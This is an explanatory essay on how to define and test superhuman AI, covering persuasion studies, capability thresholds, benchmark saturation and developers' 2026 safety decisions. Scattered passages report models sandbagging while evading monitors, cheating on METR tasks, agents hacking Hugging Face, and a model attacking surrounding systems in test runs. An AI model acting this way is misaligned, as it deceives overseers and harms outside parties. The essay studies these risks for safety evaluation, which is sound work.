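| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They had helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their earlier conversations. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, while fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised them by about 7 pence.

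The models seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human speed and length, the models did no better than the coached debaters.

Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive but were not necessarily more accurate, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People could hardly tell when a persuader was misleading them. The share of false claims correlated at only 0.05 with their impression that the other side had lied or made things up.

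Suppose that half of a system's answers are right, and a judge approves 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. An answer he approves then has a 75% chance of being right. If the system explains its wrong answers so persuasively that he approves 80% of those too, the chance falls to about 53%. That is barely better than the 50% chance for an answer picked at random, although he may feel just as sure of his verdict.

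These experiments do not show that this would happen to a careful judge. The models had instructions to persuade, the topics were political opinions with no agreed right answer, and participants had no particular reason to check what they read. A judge could limit the length of a system's explanations, check some of its claims or wait before deciding. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the first three experiments, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though it was still larger than the effect of talking to a person.

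An opponent may also help the judge, because a second system in a debate has an incentive to point out false claims. Nobody in these conversations argued the other side. In Khan and colleagues' experiments on stories, judges became more accurate when the debaters on both sides were more persuasive. However, those debaters could support their claims with quotations that the judge knew were genuine. A judge of political or scientific arguments will often have nothing so easy to check.

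## Defining a threshold for superhuman intelligence

To define superhuman intelligence, we have to say which people a machine must outperform and at which tasks. Outperforming one person at one task is not enough, but nobody could check whether a machine outperforms everyone at everything. Researchers have proposed several thresholds between these extremes.

### Levels based on percentiles

The best-known scale, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Position*, 2023), has five levels above "no AI". It compares a system with adults who already have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing would be judged only against that of people who are fluent and literate.

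| Level | Minimum performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

To be rated at a given level as a general system, an AI must perform at that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It can be much better or worse on the rest. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues put the leading chatbots at level 1 because they were competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks.

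*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, reports Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's objection that the scale has five grades of performance but only two of breadth, "narrow" and "general". A system could be good at ten kinds of task or ten thousand, so they propose five levels of generality too.

Sampling is enough to test the middle levels but not the top one. Suppose a system outperforms all 300 skilled adults in a random sample. If 1% of skilled adults could beat it, the chance that the sample included none of them would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the system has probably reached level 4. To rule out with the same confidence that one person in 10,000 could beat it, the testers would need about 30,000 people. To show that nobody could beat it, they would have to find the best person in the world, which is possible in chess because it has rankings that identify this person,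 but hospital management has no such rankings.

A standard set of tasks is also missing, and Morris and colleagues accept that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without one. Three years later, another Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), still finds that the field lacks empirical grounding, and proposes a list of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. Such a list could help to show that a system had reached human level but, by the subset argument, would be much less useful for measuring how far beyond that level the system was.

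### Beating groups of experts

A system could outperform every individual and still achieve less than a large company or a research field. Genewein and colleagues therefore compare a superintelligence with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and textbooks of 2010. To qualify, a system must reliably do better than such groups on virtually all tasks, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. Genewein and colleagues add that a system that only matched human experts across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a lesser form of superintelligence.

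Nobody could run this comparison, because it would require 20,000 experts to work for ten years and to forget everything they had learned since 2010. At $100,000 a year each, their 200,000 years of work would cost $20 billion for one problem.

The best substitute is the historical record. If a research field of 20,000 people failed to solve a problem in ten years and a system solved it in one, the system would have met the standard for that problem. But few problems have occupied that many people, and real research fields are not well coordinated, so the record understates what the imagined group could do.

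*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that combine people and AI, defines the comparison with groups differently. It calls an AI "supercompetent" if it is better than every person in every productive domain, and "superintelligent" if its abilities exceed every possible average of human abilities. An average cannot exceed the best member's score, so the second definition adds little for productive skills. However, it also covers coordination, which the model treats as a separate ability. Suppose the best human engineer scores 9 for engineering and the best human manager scores 8 for coordination. An AI that scores 10 for engineering and 5 for coordination is supercompetent but not superintelligent, and a firm that used it might still want the manager.

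### A statistical test

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, offers a more exact threshold. The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by the energy they could use. Chojecki ranks AI systems from simple automation up to superintelligence, and sets six requirements for the top level. The main one compares the system with teams of human experts on several families of tasks. For each family, the system's margin is

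m = (q_A − q_H) / (s / √n),

where q_A is the system's average score, q_H is the experts' average score, n is the number of tasks in the family and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores from task to task. Chojecki suggests that a system should need a margin of at least 2.

For example, suppose a system averages 0.80 on 25 tasks, the experts average 0.70, and s is 0.25. The margin is 0.10 / (0.25/5) = 2, so the system passes. If the family had 2,500 tasks, a lead of only 0.01 would give the same margin, since 0.01 / (0.25/50) is also 2. The formula measures how sure we can be that the system is better, so a trivially better system could pass if the test were long enough. Also requiring a minimum lead, such as 0.1, would prevent this.

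The rule can also fail a system whose true margin is high enough to pass. Chojecki requires a margin of 2 in every family, although he also states a looser requirement of 95% of families. If a system's true margin were 3 in each of 20 families, random variation would leave its measured margin above 2 about 84% of the time in any one family, but only about 3% of the time in all 20. The looser requirement would let the system miss one family, which would raise its chance of passing to about 15%.

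Chojecki allows testers to replace the expert teams with the best automated systems. If they did so when the best existing AI already outperformed every expert, a new system could also outperform every expert and still fail, because it would be compared with that AI instead of with people.

The other requirements cover things like cost, innovation and whether the system's self-improvement is speeding up. A system that beat every expert team at everything but had stopped improving would not qualify, which is odd for a definition of superintelligence. Chojecki specifies tests for the scale but illustrates the scale only with synthetic data. He also proves that a less capable system that improves itself fast enough must eventually reach the top level. The proof assumes that each margin below 2 keeps growing at some minimum rate, which is much of what a sceptic would doubt.

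### A definition that allows no defeats

*Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) defines superhuman AI through two-player games. Such an AI must outperform a representative person in at least one game, never do worse than that person over repeated play in any game, and never play in a way that experts would judge below average. Ismail accepts that the last condition makes the label partly subjective.

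He then argues that people could prevent such an AI from existing by insisting on access to its program. His example is the centipede game, in which players take turns to stop or continue. Continuing increases the total prize, but the player who stops gets the larger share. In theory, perfectly rational players would stop at once. Real people usually continue for a while and earn more, so an AI that stopped at once would perform below average. If it continued, a person who had read its program could stop just before it did and get the larger share.

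A chess champion who had to give her opponent her complete strategy before each game might also lose. Her loss would be weak evidence of which player is more intelligent, because it would depend on the opponent knowing her plan. KataGo's defeats similarly suggest that a threshold is too strict for most purposes if a single weakness is enough to fail it.

The table compares the three main proposals.

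| Threshold | Who the system must beat | Tasks | Could anyone run the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top percentile level | Every skilled adult | Most non-physical tasks, with no agreed list | Only where we know who the best people are |
| Statistical margin | Expert teams or the best existing AI | A fixed set of task families | Yes, at considerable expense |
| Large expert groups | Tens of thousands of experts over ten years | Virtually all tasks | No |

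### Why the human side moves

People perform better with better tools, including AI. Suppose a team of experts scores 60 on a set of problems with 2010 technology and 80 with today's AI assistants, while a new system working alone scores 75. The system is superhuman by the 2010 standard but not by today's. Today's standard is more useful to an employer who is thinking of replacing the team, but the 2010 standard is better for tracking progress because it stays the same.

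Genewein and colleagues point out that if people could use any tool, they could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task, so no system could ever count as superhuman. They limit people to the technology of 2010 partly to rule this out, since they consider that technology insufficient for building a superintelligence in ten years.

They also consider a definition that doesn't fix a date. A system would be a superintelligence if it performed virtually the same alone as with a large group of people. They call this "human obsolescence". In chess, for example, strong players working with a computer could once beat a computer playing alone, but today's programs are so strong that a human partner probably adds very little.

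A practical advantage of this definition is that testers could give a system some problems to solve alone and similar problems to solve with human help, then compare the results. The human helpers would not need to know how to solve the problems on their own, so the test could include work far beyond human ability, provided somebody could check the answers.

Genewein and colleagues set the definition aside for two reasons. First, it could put the threshold much higher, because people who use AI well might keep contributing to systems that are already far beyond any unaided group. Second, its name encourages the mistaken belief that people would be obsolete. Even if people could add nothing to a system's thinking, somebody would still have to direct it towards results that people find useful.

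People might make a system worse by overruling its correct answers, so the test should measure whether they improve it, not whether the scores with and without human help are equal. If both scores reached the maximum, the result would show only that the problems were too easy.

### How quickly recent tests filled up

While researchers debated definitions, AI systems passed many of the tests that people had hoped would remain difficult. One was Tier 4, the hardest section of Epoch AI's FrontierMath collection of mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. In June 2026 it released a corrected version with 43 problems, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of the whole collection. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI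 declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch.

The corrections explain only part of the rise. Even if 42% of the original answers had been wrong, a perfect solver would have scored 58%, far above the best model's 5%.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. Zhang reports that in September, about six months after the release, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test setup and 99.9% with another called the Provider Adapter.

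The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the information available to the model as it plays. The model got the higher score on a lower effort setting, so extra effort does not explain the difference. With a threshold of 85%, the same model would have both passed and failed.

Which score is fairer depends on what the setup contributes. We normally let people take notes during a long puzzle, so a general method for managing notes seems a reasonable part of an AI system. If the setup had included hints about these games, its designers would have supplied some of the intelligence, as researchers did when they encoded Raven's puzzles by hand. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the standard setup to compare models from different companies.

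Saturation is also common among less famous tests. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks and found high saturation in 15 and very high saturation in another 14. Its saturation index measures how close together the leading models' scores are, so it can be high even when they all do badly. Saturation therefore doesn't show that AI has reached human level, and a test can still separate models after they have all passed the human score.

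The index is

S = exp(−R²),

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the uncertainty in that gap. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the uncertainty as if a test had only the square root of its actual number of questions, to stop a few enormous tests from dominating the results.

This choice greatly affects the index. If a test has 400 questions, and the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 84%, treating it as a test of 20 questions gives an index of about 0.73 (high saturation), while using all 400 gives about 0.002 (very low). When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full number of questions, the tests stayed in roughly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same category. The figure of 29 out of 60 is therefore much less certain than the finding that some tests are more saturated than others.

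Older tests tended to be more saturated, although the trend was too weak to rule out chance. Tests written by experts were less saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 tests kept them secret.

### Measuring ability in human working time

METR's time horizon avoids the maximum score of an ordinary test by measuring difficulty in hours of human work. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an AI model and fits a curve to the results:

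chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time the task takes a person, k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of four hours does not mean that the model works for four hours. It may finish in minutes.

In January 2026, METR reported a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). A correction in March 2026 reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%.

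METR's time-horizon scale has no maximum in theory, but METR needs tasks long enough to challenge the model. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its horizon is beyond them, and METR has to extrapolate beyond its data. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

A small change in results can then change the estimated horizon a lot. Suppose that k is 1 and the longest tasks take people 16 hours. If a model completes seven out of ten of these tasks, the curve gives a horizon of about 37 hours. If it completes nine, the horizon is 144 hours, almost four times as long.

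This helps explain the results of METR's June 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR estimated 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated. It did not consider the figures robust, and its public tracker had no later estimate in early September.

No way of scoring attempts in which a model cheated is entirely satisfactory. Counting them as failures lowers the estimate, which may then be too low if the model could have done the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes raises the estimate by crediting the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out gives a result in between, but assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. If it cheated mainly on the tasks it found hardest, the estimate would still be too high.

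Longer tasks would help, but testers would have to time people doing them. A 270-hour task takes almost seven working weeks. If three experts each did ten such tasks at $100 an hour, their pay alone would be $810,000, and some of them would probably give up before they finished. Tasks that no person can complete have no human completion time. Testers could order these tasks another way, such as by how often different AI systems succeed, but the results would no longer be in hours of human work.

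The unit also changes if the people who set the times use better tools. A programming task that once took ten hours might take two with an AI assistant. Horizons from different years are comparable only if those people had similar help.

### Why difficult questions become scarce

The cost of timing experts is one example of a wider problem with replacing old tests. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that a test becomes less useful as AI improves, and that each replacement costs more than the last. In their model, as in item response theory, a question loses value when it becomes too easy for the leading systems. It also loses value if developers have seen it or trained their systems on similar questions.

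Suppose a test has 90 easy questions that each provide 0.01 units of information and 10 hard ones that each provide 1 unit. The hard questions provide 10 of the 10.9 units. If the leading systems improve until the hard questions are as uninformative as the easy ones, the whole test will provide only 1 unit.

Writing new hard questions takes people who know a subject deeply and understand where AI systems tend to fail. Esposito and Zhang argue that such people are rare and that hiring many writers with less expertise does not replace them. They therefore assume that the cost of a useful question rises faster and faster as AI improves.

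The evidence comes from more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance, hired by the company micro1 to help train and evaluate AI. Most earned more per hour for this work than in their main jobs, and this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This supports the claim that difficult evaluation work is scarce. But the figures come from one company at one stage of AI progress, so they cannot show that costs will accelerate.

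The model also explains why companies may write too few good tests even when they could afford more. Suppose one new question costs $5,000 to write and is worth $10,000 to the people who rely on the results, but its author can earn only $3,000 from it. A private company would lose $2,000 by writing the question, even though society would gain from it. Companies may also prefer tests on which their own products do well. Esposito and Zhang recommend public funding, independent management, and keeping the questions secret while publishing the methods used to write and check them.

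The shortage is less severe in subjects where a computer can generate and mark the questions, as in Zhang's exam. Nobody has a similar method for medical judgement or legal argument, where experts may disagree about the right answer.

### Have the goalposts moved?

Because tests are replaced so quickly, some people complain that critics of AI redefine intelligence whenever a machine meets the old standard. If passing a test only leads to a new one, no result could convince the critics. The computer scientist Larry Tesler reportedly joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, is typical. According to Esposito and Zhang, AI systems beat the human score within 18 months of its release, and researchers moved on to harder tests.

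The critics reply that the old tests never showed what people thought they did. Deep Blue beat the world champion at chess but could do nothing else. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Morris and colleagues note that modern language models pass some versions of this test, and that in practice it often shows how easy it is to fool people.

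Both complaints can be right, because they can concern different claims. Someone who predicted in 2025 that no AI would master FrontierMath Tier 4 within a decade was wrong, whatever the test measures. The claim that only a generally intelligent system could master it is about what a pass would prove, and later evidence could undermine that claim.

Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a system has general intelligence. We expect 90% of general systems to pass a test, and only 5% of narrow ones. If the system passes, the chance that it is general rises to about 67%. Then we learn that 60% of narrow systems can pass as well. A pass now raises the chance to only about 14%. We have learned that the test was poor evidence of general intelligence, without changing what we mean by the term.

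This reasoning is sound only if we have grounds for calling those systems narrow other than the fact that they passed the test. With Deep Blue, those grounds were obvious. But a critic who calls a system narrow only because it passed a test that machines are not supposed to pass is arguing in a circle.

Some critics have set their standards in advance. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus listed five challenges for AI: understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write a 10,000-line program without errors, and turn ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. The Lean proofs of 2026 come close to meeting the last, although the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not follow the written argument exactly. Cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen remains a much harder test for a system without a body. Morris and colleagues doubt that passing all five would be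 enough to establish general intelligence, so even a list written in advance may not settle the argument.

Standards can also become easier to meet. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already AGI because they could attempt a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues answered that breadth is not enough if the system often gets the tasks wrong. A developer that adopts the looser definition once its own product meets it has shifted the standard as much as any critic who tightens it.

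Publishing the pass mark, test setup and human comparison group in advance would prevent some of these disputes. It would also help to state what a pass would prove and which later failures would count against that conclusion. Critics who name such a failure before the test are not changing the standard if they later find it. An objection first raised after the machine has passed may still be correct, but it needs its own evidence.

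## What the dispute means for catastrophic risk

AI developers already set some thresholds in advance for abilities that could help cause a catastrophe, such as designing a biological weapon. Misjudging whether a system has reached one of these thresholds matters more than misjudging whether to call it superintelligent, because developers use the first judgement to decide how to train the system, who may use it and which safeguards it needs.

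### How a dangerous ability could go unnoticed

The main worry is that a system could become dangerous without its developer realising. It might happen like this:

1. A system becomes able to do something dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks without help.
2. The tests in use don't reveal the ability.
3. The developer treats the results as the most the system can do, when they show only the least.
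4. The developer continues training the system, releases it or connects it to other computers, with safeguards meant for a weaker system.
5. Someone misuses the ability, or the system uses it in a way that nobody authorised.

None of these steps requires the system to be more intelligent than people overall, since it could be superhuman at hacking and poor at everything else. The second step also has ordinary causes. The system may have reached the test's ceiling or held back, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too few tools.

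A developer could miss a dangerous ability in an AI system even if people can recognise superior intelligence, because the existing tests may be too easy to measure it. The developer could then write harder tests or study what the system does outside them. The strong claim, that people cannot recognise superior intelligence at all, would make the problem permanent. No better test would reveal the ability, and people might not trace the harm to the system even after it happened.

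A perfect score is at least a sign to the developer that a test may be too easy, but other failures give no sign. Mahran points out in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that a pass from a judge who perceives too little looks exactly like a pass from an adequate judge. Similarly, if a system imitated a weaker one exactly, no test of its answers could tell the two apart. A developer who argues from such tests alone that a system lacks an ability must therefore assume that the system was trying to do well.

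That assumption is hard to check from outside. To guard against underestimating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR relied partly on OpenAI's assurances that the model was not especially likely to hide its abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. The evidence comes largely from experiments in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so it shows that Astra could hide an ability but gives little reason to think it has.

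### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Developers' safety frameworks name dangerous abilities and set out rules for responding to them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The table summarises four thresholds as defined in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks.

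| Threshold | What a system at this level could do |
|---|---|
| Critical cybersecurity (OpenAI) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal |
| CB-1 (Anthropic) | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
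| CB-2 (Anthropic) | Replace the rare experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons of this kind |
| Automated research (Anthropic) | Do the work of large, top-level research teams in fields such as AI, or dramatically speed it up |

For a system that may be at CB-1, Anthropic adds automated real-time screening of conversations, limits on who can get an exemption, rewards for reporting ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model. OpenAI requires stronger protection for a system at its Critical level both during development and before release.

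How well such a framework works once a test is no longer informative depends on the burden of proof. A developer that adds safeguards only when tests prove that a system has an ability will then add too few, while one that adds them unless tests rule the ability out will add more. Both companies followed the second rule in important decisions in 2026.

*Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests on an earlier model, reports that the February 2026 version of the company's policy puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. An overall assessment suits uncertain evidence better, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell when the policy requires Anthropic to act.

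### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It had not finished testing, but it immediately tightened security around the model, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent for risky actions, and paused internal activities that did not meet the new requirements.

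The concern also grew because in July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and Astra's possible abilities as reasons for stronger safeguards throughout training.

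Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of OpenAI's tests, which measures whether a model can build attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it wrote a new test using 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that had not been public. Experts then tried Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

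OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, 25 days after saying it could not rule this out. It released the model two days later, but gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI was judging its own product, which is normally a reason for caution. But the designation brought delays and restrictions, so it is more credible than a finding by OpenAI that a model was safe.

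### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic had more trouble finding a decisive test for biological weapons, because nobody can safely check whether a model could help make one by having it do so. On 22 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2. It found the model only modestly different from Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had assessed three weeks earlier.

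Automated tests could no longer rule out that Mythos 5.1 had passed the CB-1 threshold. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic acknowledged that it was difficult to be fully confident whether the model had passed the threshold, and treated the model as if it had.

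The finding on CB-2 relied more on human judgement. Experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 reported that it had few new ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that took considerable expertise to notice. Two of the chemistry experts thought it about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it zero, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches.

In a separate exercise, teams used the model to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell plans by plant-disease specialists from plans by general microbiologists. This suggests the model can make up for much of the expertise a team lacks, at least in planning. Specialists still noticed technical problems the model had missed.

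Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it already used for its Fable models, although it had concluded that the model was below CB-2. The safeguards reduce the damage if that conclusion is wrong. The conclusion still matters, because Anthropic might have restricted the model further, or delayed it, if it had found CB-2 abilities.

For research, Anthropic measured AI's effect on the pace of its own AI development. It found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI, and judged Opus 5.5 to be far from replacing its researchers. This measure can still be used when models reach the maximum score on tests, but it can only detect an acceleration after it has begun. If "sustained" meant three months, Anthropic would have done work that previously took six months before it could confirm a doubling.

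METR (2026) checked the same question from outside, using five tasks and ten working days of access. Anthropic reports that external testing agreed with its own conclusion. But METR did not try to verify whether the model met any of Anthropic's thresholds, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the previous model, that Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were completely saturated and that the company was relying on "vibes". Careful judgement by people who use a model every day is better evidence than "vibes" suggests, but outsiders cannot repeat it. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested Mythos 5.1 on planning a simulated influence campaign. The model scored in the range for one of Anthropic's thresholds on harmful manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive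 because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people.

### The case for testing particular abilities

Critics of a single intelligence scale can answer the threat model by arguing that a catastrophe requires particular abilities, which developers can test one at a time without a general measure such as the time horizon. METR (2026) acknowledged that by June the time horizon no longer gave a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's case supports the critics' view, because OpenAI showed that the model could break into well-defended software by having it do so, without having to decide how intelligent it was.

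Partial abilities should also give some warning. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical, in February 2026, about seven months before it designated Astra. It strengthened its safeguards with each release in between.

Testers get more warning if they measure the steps of a dangerous task as well as the whole. Suppose an attack has 20 steps that must all succeed. A system that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the attack about 36% of the time, and at 99%, about 82%. Someone who tested only complete attacks would see a sudden jump and miss the steady improvement in the steps.

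The improvement may not always be steady. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale", that is, as models get larger. If a system went from 80% to 99% per step in a single training run, its developer would have no intermediate model to learn from unless it tested the system during training.

### Dangers that nobody has thought to test

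Testing for specific abilities can reveal only the abilities someone thought to test. According to a copy of OpenAI's text hosted on Longterm Wiki, the company tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Requiring dangers to be measurable makes the rule usable, but it excludes any danger that nobody knows how to measure. Anthropic's case that the risk from misaligned models is low includes the claim that its "threat modeling is sufficient", so the conclusion depends partly on Anthropic having thought of the important ways things could go wrong.

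Burden explains why testers can't solve this by trying every task. People can combine tasks for a general system however they like, for instance by asking it to solve an equation in Latin verse. The number of tests needed for the same coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. If tasks vary in 10 ways, with five possibilities for each, there are about 10 million combinations, and with 20 ways there are about 95 trillion.

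The Hugging Face incident shows that developers may test for a dangerous behaviour only after it has occurred. After its agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI built a test that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. The test seems useful. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

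People can recognise a danger they failed to foresee once they see its effects, as they did in this case. Only effects that people could not notice or trace to the system would support the strong claim. But recognising a danger afterwards helps little if the harm is irreversible, so incomplete tests are a serious problem even if people can recognise superior intelligence perfectly.

### The costs of underestimating and overestimating a system

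If a developer underestimates a system, people may suffer harm that better safeguards would have prevented. If it overestimates one, people lose useful work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including defensive security work and some tasks not obviously related to security. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic sends most cybersecurity requests made to Opus 5.5 to an older model. Biologists have to apply for an exemption if the safeguards obstruct their research.

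Even an accurate filter can inconvenience many people. Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 99% of malicious requests but also blocks 1% of harmless ones. It would block about 1,000 harmless requests for every malicious one it catches.

A simple calculation shows why a developer might accept such costs before it is sure that a system is dangerous. Extra safeguards are worthwhile if

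p × s × L > C,

where p is the chance that the system has passed the threshold, L is the expected loss if it has and the developer adds no safeguards, s is the share of that loss the safeguards would prevent, and C is their cost. If L is $10 billion, s is one half and C is $50 million, the safeguards are worthwhile whenever p is above 1%. A developer that was 98% sure its system was below the threshold should still add them. On these figures, "cannot rule out" is a sensible trigger.

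The same formula can justify almost anything if the possible loss is large enough. If L were $100 trillion, the safeguards would be worthwhile at a probability of one in a million, and no test could show that the true probability was lower. The formula also leaves out any harm from safeguards beyond their cost. For example, keeping a model from defenders could leave other people's systems easier to attack.

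Safeguards may also be worthwhile for society but not for the developer, which pays for them while other people bear most of the loss. In the first example, a developer that expected to bear only 1% of the $10 billion loss would at best break even on the safeguards, even if it were certain that the system was dangerous. This is a reason to involve outsiders in the decision, whichever side is right about measuring intelligence.

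Another reason for caution is that a developer can relax a safeguard after further testing, as both companies plan to do, but can't undo an attack.

### Could an evaluation crisis slow progress?

Genewein and colleagues raise the possibility that a crisis in evaluation could itself slow AI progress. Developers use tests to decide which of two versions of a system to keep, and this becomes harder when both score close to the maximum. Suppose a new version makes a fifth fewer mistakes than the old one. If the error rate falls from 50% to 40%, about 200 questions are enough to make the difference twice its standard error. If it falls from 1% to 0.8%, the developer needs about 18,000 questions.

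A slowdown of this kind would give people more time to improve their tests, but it wouldn't protect them reliably. More computing power could still make a system more capable, even if its developer couldn't measure the gain. Progress would also slow least in fields where a program can check whether the system succeeded. These include mathematics but also much of hacking, where an attack either works or fails.
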